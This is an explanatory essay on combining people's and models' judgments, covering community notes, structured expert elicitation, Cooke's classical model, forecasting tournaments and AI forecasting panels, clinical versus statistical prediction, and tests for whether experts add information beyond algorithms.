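In 2025, Meta replaced third-party fact-checking in the United States with community notes. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, says that the feature covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads and that Meta does not decide what people write or how they rate it. As on X, a note is more likely to appear if people who have rated differently in the past agree that it is helpful. Meta requires contributors to be adults in an eligible country, with an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Evidence from X can't show how well this works on Meta's apps, because the posts, raters and political divisions may differ.

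In Polis, a tool for public consultations, people vote on short statements written by other participants. As Wojcik and colleagues describe it, Polis sorts participants into clusters with similar votes and highlights statements that have support in every cluster. Community Notes instead places each rater on a continuous line.

A simple way to score support across clusters is to multiply their approval rates. If the left and right in the first example were two clusters, note A would score 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.14 and note B 0.84 × 0.76 = 0.64, the same order as in Community Notes. But the two methods can produce different rankings. A statement with 100% support in one cluster and 50% in the other scores 0.50, slightly less than one with 72% in both (0.52). In the simplified Community Notes model, the first would rank higher because its average across the two sides is 75%. Someone also has to decide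 how many clusters there are, and a small group that gets merged into a larger one can no longer hold down a statement's score.

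## Combining experts' probabilities

Community Notes turns people's ratings into a decision to show or hide a note. Other decisions need a number, such as the chance that a volcano will erupt this month or how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains that formal expert judgment is needed when existing data and models cannot supply the information. That lack of data also makes the experts' answers hard to check.

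### From the question to a group estimate

A structured elicitation fixes its steps in advance, starting with the wording of the questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The organisers told 48 experts that 11,277 samples of raw ground beef were tested in 2016, and asked how many contained Salmonella. The question specifies the product, the year and the number of samples, so only one answer can be right. If the organisers had asked how common Salmonella is in beef, some experts might have thought of steaks and others of ground beef.

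Experts then answer alone, before anyone influential has spoken. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), for each quantity they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best estimate, and their confidence that the range contains the truth (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*). Experts who choose their own level of confidence tend to be less overconfident than those who have to give fixed quantiles.

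The organiser has to convert the ranges to the same confidence level before pooling them. Suppose an expert's best estimate is that 20% of a reef will bleach, and she is 60% sure the true figure is between 10% and 30%. Multiplying the distance from her best estimate to each end of the range by 80/60 gives an 80% range of about 7% to 33%.

Next, the experts see one another's answers, discuss them and privately revise their own. Delphi and SHELF, two other common methods, organise this stage differently.

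| Method | How experts exchange views | How the group gets one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | A facilitator circulates anonymous answers and reasons over several rounds | Usually the median or average of the last round |
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | Experts meet after writing down their own estimates | They agree on what an impartial observer might believe after hearing them |
| IDEA | Experts talk between two private rounds | Usually an average with equal weights |

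Delphi and IDEA use experts' judgments as inputs to an algorithm when a fixed rule produces the final figure, whereas in SHELF the experts combine their judgments themselves. They can allow for overlapping evidence that a formula would leave out, but a persuasive member can also sway the group.

Discussion seems to improve experts' predictions. In a study of the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues asked 58 experts in eight groups to predict 13 future monitoring results by email. They report that the experts' answers improved after discussion. The group averages were often more accurate than the middle-ranked individual. Some people beat their group, but nobody could have identified them from their credentials.

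### Averaging opinions and adding evidence

Suppose three geologists each put a 70% chance on an eruption this year. The average is 70%, but that is too low if the chance was 50% before any of them looked and each then studied independent evidence. Each geologist's evidence multiplies the odds of an eruption by 7/3, so the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%.

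For any starting probability, the calculation is

log-odds(combined) = log-odds(start) + Σ (log-odds(expert) − log-odds(start))

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If eruptions happen in only 10% of years, an expert who says 70% must have seen strong evidence, and three such experts together support a probability of 99.9%. If eruptions happen in 70% of years, the experts' answers contain no new evidence and the result stays at 70%.

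Extremizing is a compromise between averaging and adding. It multiplies the average log-odds by a constant, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. For the three geologists, a constant of 1 leaves the answer at 70%, 1.5 gives 78%, 2 gives 84% and 3 gives the full 93%. The right constant depends on how much of the experts' evidence overlaps, and a designer can estimate it if there are enough past questions with known answers.

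Extremizing is harmful when the experts rely on the same evidence. If all three geologists read the same seismograph, 70% may be right. Reporting 93% would then worsen the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26.

Shared evidence can also bias the plain average. *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker, 2022) shows that adding more experts does not remove this error. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Everyone sees the same set of flips, 80% of them heads, and each person also sees an equally large private set. Across many people, the private sets average 60% heads, so the average estimate is 70%.

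One remedy is to ask people to predict the average of the others' estimates too, much as the surprisingly popular rule does for votes. In this example, each person's prediction gives half the weight to the shared 80% and half to their own estimate of the coin, so the predictions average 75%. The gap between the average prediction and the average estimate shows which way the shared flips have pulled the answers. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes three times the average estimate minus twice the average prediction, which is 3 × 70 − 2 × 75 = 60% here. This is exactly right only because the shared and private flips count equally. Extremizing would have moved the answer up from 70%, in the wrong direction.

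Rilling tested the formula on 12 datasets, including coin flips, calorie counts and general knowledge. It beat the simple average on all 12, and on eight of them it had the lowest error of seven methods. The error fell by a quarter on the easiest general knowledge questions but by only 3% on one set of basketball games. The crowds had roughly 50 to 165 members, and the proof that the formula does no harm also assumes a large crowd, so the formula is less suitable for a panel of six volcanologists.

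When experts give ranges, averaging the ends of the ranges can give a different result from averaging the whole probability distributions. Say one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert considers likely. Averaging the distributions, which is called linear pooling, keeps both experts' ranges as possibilities.

In the beef study, the true number of positive samples was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that pooling the distributions and then taking the median made the typical error about 31% smaller than averaging the medians did.

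### Cooke's classical model

Weighting experts equally avoids having to decide who is better. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will learn but the experts don't know. Scientists used the model to advise on the long eruption on Montserrat in the Caribbean.

Hemming and colleagues recommend seed questions that draw on the same knowledge as the real questions, use the same format and are neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard. Ideally, the seed questions are about the future, and a study typically has 10 to 15 of them. The expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for each seed question and each real question.

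Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out how the answers become weights. The three quantiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *p*ᵢ are these expected shares, *s*ᵢ the actual shares and *N* the number of questions, the mismatch is

2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed, calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a good fit, and a score near 0 means the stated probabilities are probably wrong.

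The information score is higher for narrower ranges. If an expert gives probability *p*ᵢ to an interval that covers a share *r*ᵢ of the whole scale, the score for one question is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ), and the expert's score is the average over the questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the scale gets zero. Each expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score.

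Suppose ten seed questions have the answers 35, 40, 42, 47, 49, 51, 53, 58, 65 and 75, on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same quantiles for every question.

| Expert | Quantiles | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30, 50, 70 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 75% |
| Bold | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | Under 1% |
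| Cautious | 20, 50, 80 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 25% |

The bold expert has the highest information score but almost no influence, because only four of the ten answers fell inside ranges that should have held nine. The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose pooled forecast has the highest product of calibration and information scores on the seed questions.

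Calibration has the most influence on experts' weights because it varies so much between them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times that of the worst expert on the same panel. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these 33 studies were statistically accurate.

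Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights encourage experts to answer each question honestly. Cooke's proof that they do covers only the long run, because the calibration score is computed from the whole set of answers. On ten questions, an expert could give very wide ranges for nine and a deliberately absurd one for the tenth, to produce the one expected miss. This would make the answers less informative, but it shows that the score is not proper for individual questions.

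Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, defends the choice of score with two imaginary weather forecasters. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second gives a 5% to 45% chance of rain on 500 days that all stay dry, and a 55% to 95% chance on another 500 days when it always rains. The second has a much better Brier score (0.08 against 0.17) despite terrible calibration. Cooke sees this as a fault in such scores, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would want the second forecaster, so the example better supports choosing a score to suit the decision.

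### Whether the weights beat a simple average

In early comparisons, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that these comparisons used the model's own measure of success and the same seed questions used to set the weights. A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights.

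Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Cooke instead split the questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads. If the weights depend on how well each expert predicted the tosses, the two experts get equal weight and the combined probability of heads is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%, even though the removed toss, which the pool is tested on,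 was a tail. The example uses simpler weights than the classical model does, so it shows the direction of the bias but not its size.

Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 studies to set performance weights and tested the weights on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies. Their combined score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights. In a later update by Cooke and colleagues, performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies.

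Performance weights improved on equal weights by giving narrower ranges. On new questions, they were slightly less well calibrated (an average score of 0.43 against 0.54) but substantially more informative. Doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. A planner choosing between two flood defences may value the narrower ranges, while one who mainly fears an extreme flood might prefer the better-calibrated equal weights.

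Performance weights also improved single best estimates. Cooke and colleagues report 65% less error than with averaged medians, but they calculated that the averaged medians' error was 1.65 times as large, which makes the reduction about 39%.

For their most persuasive evidence that experts really differ, they randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel. This should change little if some experts did better only by luck. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones by far more than chance would explain. Cooke developed the model and co-wrote most of these favourable tests, but the data are public. Hemming and colleagues found that performance weights can improve estimates from the IDEA protocol but are not guaranteed to. In one of the 33 studies, on surgery in San Diego, performance weights did worse at every split size.

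### How much ten seed questions can show

Ten questions are too few to judge an expert reliably. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing at most two of the ten, which would look respectable.

Seed questions may also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the answers can depend on a common cause. For example, if economists forecast next year's inflation in ten neighbouring countries just before a war doubles the price of oil, even a well-calibrated economist could miss all ten. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the usual score counts these as ten separate failures. In simulations, a test based on the score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

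Calleo estimates that in three real studies, on conflict, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions contained as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The simplest correction uses this smaller number in the mismatch formula. In the earlier example, if the ten questions were equivalent to only five independent ones, the bold expert's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.06 and their weight from under 1% to 13%.

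The correction sometimes matters less. When Calleo assumed that the questions in 45 published studies were equivalent to between half and four-fifths as many independent ones, the correction moved more than 5% of the total weight between experts in 29–44% of the studies. Adding similar questions has limited value. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones.

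### Forecasting tournaments

Questions about current events provide more evidence about forecasters because many are resolved within months. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. It selected a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 participants, based on their track records. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving no weight to 98% of the participants.

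Its algorithm also extremized. In an interview quoted in *Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm* (Collins, 2018), Tetlock describes a method that drew on the latest or best forecasts and then extremized according to how diverse the forecasters' views were. Diversity matters because people who start from different views are less likely to rely on the same evidence.

Tetlock entered the tournament himself and often adjusted the algorithm's answers. He says he came about 35th among the superforecasters and would have come second if he had submitted the algorithm's answers unchanged. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that even someone who knew the research well could not easily improve on the pooled judgments.

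IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition compared people, machines and combinations of the two. Tetlock expected machines to do better on questions with long statistical records, such as economic growth, although people might notice coming turbulence that a model would miss. He thought machines would do poorly on one-off questions, such as whether doctors would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's body. He made these predictions in 2018, before language models could search the news and reason about such questions.

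### Expert panels on AI

Forecasts about AI need expert judgment because past data are a poor guide to systems that don't exist yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from a related project, collects forecasts of how AI will affect the US economy.

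*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement each explained about half of the variation in their forecasts. A report that gives only the typical expert's range therefore understates the panel's uncertainty. For example, if each expert's forecast of a test score has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the experts' best estimates also have a standard deviation of 10, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.

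According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after an error in presenting a question that asked experts to predict the panel's own verdict. An expert who expects a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" might still be certain that progress will be moderate, so the forecast should not be read as a 25% chance of rapid progress.

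In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

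Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Giving more weight to the people who were right might correct such a shared error. The institute says it wants to identify those people and learn what they believe about other questions.

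Pooled forecasts about AI are not always too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the pooled forecasts in its 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel quickly raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and the survey of April and May 2026.

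Short-term questions are the nearest thing to seed questions for long-term risks, such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. But predicting next year's AI benchmark scores may take different knowledge from predicting a catastrophe. The scores also all depend on the general pace of AI progress, so one unexpected advance can make a forecaster wrong about ten benchmarks at once. Weights based on those ten results would have the problem that Calleo describes.

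### AI systems as forecasters

Developers of AI forecasting systems use many of the same pooling methods. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that 86% of the winning bots in a set of autumn 2025 competitions combined several forecasts. It estimates that good supporting software, such as tools for research and pooling, is worth about nine months of improvement in the underlying language models.

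The review also recommends adjusting forecasts afterwards. One common method, Platt scaling, multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one constant and adds another, both fitted to past questions. When the first constant is above 1 and the second is zero, this is the same calculation as extremizing. Fitting the constants to real outcomes is especially important for a bot that asks one language model the same question ten times, because the ten answers are far from independent.

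Cooke's weights can also combine different language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that the weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, though they weren't best on every measure. Majority vote and equal averaging were competitive when all the models were strong, as they often are when human judges are good. It is also easier to test models than people on hundreds of seed questions, because models don't tire, but they may have seen the answers in training.

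Comparing AI systems with people requires forecasts of the same questions made at the same time, because a later forecast can draw on more news. The result also depends on which people the system is compared with, since a pooled group of superforecasters is much harder to beat than a typical individual. A system that searches the web may find a betting market's odds or a human crowd's published forecast, and if it relies on them, its score partly measures those people's judgment.

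## Expert ratings as variables in a prediction formula

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would respond to treatment. A clinician can make a judgment from the patient's test scores, or a formula can multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. Dawes (1972) reports in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that Meehl reviewed roughly 20 studies, and that the formula predicted at least as well as the clinicians in every one. More than ten years later, Meehl knew of only one study in which clinicians had done better, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed that one.

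Later evidence supported the same conclusion. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, in which he cites Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis of 136 studies. Clinicians were more accurate than a formula in no more than 5% of the studies.

In the studies that Dawes discusses, the clinicians and the formulas worked from the same coded information. The comparisons left out a clinician's personal reactions, such as dislike of a patient. The studies therefore tested how well people combine information, which Sawyer distinguished from how well they collect it.

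### Seeing features and weighing them

*Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (Luchins, 2012) describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The pathologists coded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same pathologists had coded did predict survival.

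This can happen even if a pathologist sees every feature correctly. Suppose patients live five years on average, feature A shortens survival by two years, and feature B lengthens it by two. A pathologist who thinks both are bad signs might rate severity by counting them.

| Features in the biopsy | Severity rating | Years survived |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5 |
| A only | 1 | 3 |
| B only | 1 | 7 |
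| Both | 2 | 5 |

If the four kinds of patient are equally common, patients rated 0, 1 and 2 all live five years on average, so the rating does not help predict survival. A regression on features A and B would predict every patient's survival exactly, but the pathologist would still have to look for those features in the tissue.

Einhorn's result illustrates the difference well but is a weak basis for estimating its size. Luchins does not report how many pathologists or patients took part, or how accurate the regression was. A few pathologists can't represent the profession, and a regression with many features and few patients will partly fit chance patterns. The comparison also favoured the regression, whose weights were fitted to the patients' actual survival, while the pathologists were rating severity. Survival also depends on factors such as age and treatment.

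### Replacing the judge with a model of the judge

Designers normally fit a regression to known outcomes, but they may not have any. A university with a new degree course, for example, has no graduates whose results it could use. Judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical technique of resampling data) instead fits the formula to an expert's predictions. An admissions tutor predicts the results of 100 applicants, a regression finds the weights on test scores and grades that best reproduce those predictions, and the university uses the weights to score the other applicants.

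It seems odd that a copy of the tutor could be more accurate than the tutor. But the regression copies only the tutor's usual policy and leaves out the effects of headaches, boredom or an unusually strong previous applicant. If the part that the regression leaves out is unrelated to the outcome, then

accuracy of the judge = accuracy of the model × *R*

where accuracy is the correlation with the outcome and *R* is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the model's. A tutor with an accuracy of 0.40 and an *R* of 0.80 would have a model with an accuracy of 0.50.

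Inconsistency can reduce accuracy even in very simple tasks. Luchins describes experiments in which a light is red 60% of the time and green 40% of the time, at random. Always guessing red would be right 60% of the time. People tend to guess red on 60% of trials and green on 40%, which makes them right 52% of the time.

In the studies Dawes cites, bootstrapping nearly always helped. The model did better than the judge for all 80 University of Illinois students who predicted other students' grades, for 40 of 41 University of Oregon students, and for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who distinguished neurotic from psychotic patients.

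Dawes first explained this as the model extracting the judge's sound principles from the noise. He then tried weights that did not depend on the judge. For each of several prediction problems, an assistant generated 10,000 formulas with random weights. Only the direction of each weight was fixed, so that a higher test score always raised the prediction. Dawes also tried giving every variable the same weight. The table shows the average correlations with the outcome.

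| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by Oregon staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

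Dawes wrote that the results "surprised hell out of" him. Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every row, and better than the models of the judges in three of the five. Equal weights beat both the judges and their models in every row. They also beat the regression on outcomes in three rows. Dawes attributes this to having too few students per variable to estimate the regression's weights reliably. With the much larger sample of about 1,200 psychiatric patients, the regression was clearly best.

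Exact weights matter so little because prediction error rises slowly as a weight moves away from the best one. Suppose a test score has a correlation of *r* with the outcome, and both are in standard units. The best weight is *r*, which gives a mean squared error of 1 − *r*². A weight of *r* + *c* gives

1 − *r*² + *c*²

so a small mistake *c* does very little harm once it is squared. With *r* = 0.71, the best possible error is 0.50. A weight of 1.01, which is badly wrong, raises it only to 0.59. Mistakes across several variables also partly cancel out. In another of Dawes's examples, a formula gives four unrelated variables weights of 1, 2, −1 and −2 when they should be 2, 1, −2 and −1, and its predictions still have a correlation of 0.80 with those of the correct formula.

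Getting a variable's direction wrong is much worse. The imaginary pathologist correctly gave A and B equal weight but treated B as a bad sign when it was a good one, which made the rating useless. Equal weighting therefore still depends on someone knowing which variables matter and whether each one is a good or bad sign. Dawes concluded that human judges should choose the variables and do nothing else.

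A hospital study that Luchins describes fits this conclusion. Trainee doctors were sending 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, many of them needlessly. Researchers gave them cards with a formula based on seven signs. The trainees' decisions improved as soon as they heard about the formula, before they had the cards, and stayed better after the researchers took the cards away. Luchins infers that they had learned which signs to look for, not how to do the calculation. But something else might have caused the improvement, since it did not start and end with the use of the cards.

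An expert who knows something about the particular case should do more than choose the variables. Bootstrapping discards whatever in a judge's predictions the coded variables can't explain. Some of that comes from boredom or headaches, but some may reflect private information. If a tutor marks down an applicant after learning that the applicant's essay was copied, the model of the tutor will still give the higher score, because copying isn't one of its variables.

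### Asking only for what the algorithm lacks

Luchins repeats an example from Grove and Meehl in which a formula gives a horse an excellent chance of winning today's race, but a regular at the track knows that the horse broke its leg this morning. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking people with such knowledge how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that it doesn't use. They call the answer a private information adjustment. The more obvious approach is to ask for the person's own forecast and feed it into the formula.

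A simplified case shows why the wording matters. A shop's sales next week will be *A* + *U*, where *A* is the figure that past sales imply, which the algorithm already calculates, and *U* is the effect of something only the manager knows, such as a street festival. Asked for a forecast, the manager reports

*A* + *U* + *e* + *f*

where *e* is her random error in working out what past sales imply and *f* is her random error in judging the festival. The algorithm can subtract *A*, but it can't subtract *e*, because it has no way of telling her mistake about past sales from the effect of the festival. It is left with *U* + *e* + *f*. If the shop asks only for the adjustment, she reports *U* + *f*, and *e* never enters the data.

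The formula should then allow for the remaining error by giving her answer less than full weight. If *U* has mean zero and variance *v*, and the independent errors in her answer have total variance *n*, the best weight is *v*/(*v* + *n*). The expected squared error of the final forecast is then *vn*/(*v* + *n*). Suppose *U* has a variance of 100, *e* of 100 and *f* of 25.

| What the formula receives | Error variance in the answer | Weight on it | Expected squared error |
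|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the manager | – | – | 100 |
| Her forecast | 125 | 0.44 | 56 |
| Her adjustment | 25 | 0.80 | 20 |

Suppose an algorithm predicts 100 sales and a festival will add 20. A manager judges the festival's effect correctly but thinks past sales imply 88, so she forecasts 108. Her forecast is 8 higher than the algorithm's, and the formula raises the prediction to about 104. If she is instead asked for an adjustment to the algorithm's prediction, she says 20, and the formula raises it to 116.

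Only random error creates this advantage. If the manager always put the baseline 12 too low, a formula fitted to past weeks would add 12 back, and the two questions would work equally well. Ibrahim and colleagues prove the same for perfectly consistent forecasters. They also show that the advantage grows with people's random error in using public data and shrinks with their random error in using private information. In the example, raising the variance of *f* from 25 to 400 leaves expected errors of 83 for the forecast and 80 for the adjustment, because the manager's answer is now nearly useless either way.

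Controlled experiments with students and Mechanical Turk workers supported these predictions. Real experts face the extra difficulty of having to know what the algorithm already uses. If the shop's software has the festival in its calendar, the manager's 20 extra sales will count twice. Her plain forecast would be safer, because both figures would include the festival and its effect would cancel out when the formula compared them.

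In the Wells score, the doctor's opinion can overlap with the other six items. In a version closer to Ibrahim and colleagues' proposal, the doctor would judge only how far anything outside those items changes the risk.

An organisation could instead show the manager the algorithm's forecast and let her change it. But *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025) hypothesises that people give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have anything useful to add.

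### Testing for private information

Asking experts for adjustments is worthwhile only if they have information the algorithm lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's isn't enough to tell whether they do, because an expert can be less accurate overall and still know something useful. Showing that experts depart from the algorithm isn't enough either. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) mentions a finding that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. No sentencing algorithm would have predicted those differences, but they contained no information about the defendants.

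One way to test whether experts add information is to compare cases that are identical in the algorithm's data. If the experts use no other useful information, swapping their predictions between two such cases should not change accuracy on average.

1. Pair up cases with the same values, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin, and swap the experts' two predictions if it lands heads.
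3. Count the errors in the swapped data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find how often the swapped predictions do as well as the real ones.

If that almost never happens, the experts were telling apart cases that no algorithm using the same data could separate.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates the risk from nine items, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, and guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The outcome to be predicted was whether the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients met at least one of these criteria.

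| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes admitted | Others sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

On these figures, the score looks like a good replacement for the doctors. A cut-off of 1 missed only slightly more of the patients who had a bad outcome than the doctors did, and it sent home more of the patients who did not.

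But the doctors passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical items, swapping the two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. If the doctors had used nothing of value beyond the nine items, the two numbers should have been about equal. None of the 1,000 rounds of swapping did as well as the real decisions. The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not in the score.

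In the other 956 pairs, both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome, so swapping changed nothing. The test is therefore good evidence that the doctors had extra information, but not that they had much of it. The score also sorts laboratory results into bands, so two "identical" patients could have different haemoglobin levels, which a doctor could see and a better algorithm could use. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the nine items, which makes this explanation less likely.

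A harder problem is that the decision can affect the recorded outcome. An admitted patient might have an urgent procedure in hospital, which counts as a bad outcome, while a similar patient who was sent home might recover without one. Admission could therefore be linked to bad outcomes even if doctors admitted patients at random. Alur and colleagues argue that this effect is limited because they could see readmissions and because a different specialist decides on the procedure.

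The problem is greater when the expert's action is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to check whether college advisers' interventions predict students' results in ways that administrative records can't explain. Passing this version is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers chose the right students to help, because effective help would improve results even for students chosen at random.

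### Using expert input only where it helps

The swap test needs matching cases, which become rare as the data get more detailed. Even with only nine items, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a few patients. These groups were too small to show which patients most needed a doctor's opinion.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses larger groups. The designer first chooses a set of algorithms that would be practical to use. The method then groups cases so that, within each group, none of those algorithms can predict the outcome much better than a single prediction for the whole group. It fits a separate regression of the outcome on the expert's judgment in each group, so the judgment gets a large weight where it is informative and zero weight where it isn't.

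They prove that, in every group,

error with the expert ≤ error of any algorithm in the set − 4*C*² + 2*α*

where error is the mean squared error, *C* is the covariance between the expert's judgment and the outcome, and *α* is the largest covariance that any of the algorithms still has with the outcome inside the group.

Suppose a group contains 100 patients, of whom 50 are ill, and the algorithms can't tell them apart. Their best prediction is a 50% chance of illness for everyone, which gives an error of 0.25. A doctor says "ill" for 40 of the ill patients and 20 of the healthy ones. The regression then predicts 67% for patients she calls ill and 25% for the rest, which lowers the error to 0.208. The covariance between her judgments and the patients' actual conditions is 0.1, so the formula guarantees an improvement of at least 0.04.

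Alur and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists were about as accurate overall as eight leading algorithms at detecting collapsed areas of the lung. On 148 of the X-rays, all eight algorithms predicted that the patient had the condition. In this group, the radiologists correctly identified between 19% and 48% of the patients who did not have it, but missed between 7% and 27% of those who did.

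These rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. The algorithms predicted the condition for every patient, so they were right 106 times, while the radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. Letting a radiologist overrule the algorithms would have barely improved accuracy. But the radiologists' opinions are still useful as variables in a formula. The chance that a patient had the condition was 79% when the first radiologist said yes and 49% when the answer was no.

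The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information. They noticed something that the algorithms had not learned to use. The comparison used the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, but the probabilities behind those answers might have separated some of the 148 patients. The reference answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so any mistake that radiologists tend to share would have counted as correct.

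In another experiment, people looked at photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The algorithms used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best group of human judges was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model built from simple decision trees. But within each group of photographs that the trees could not tell apart, people's guesses still predicted which teams had escaped.

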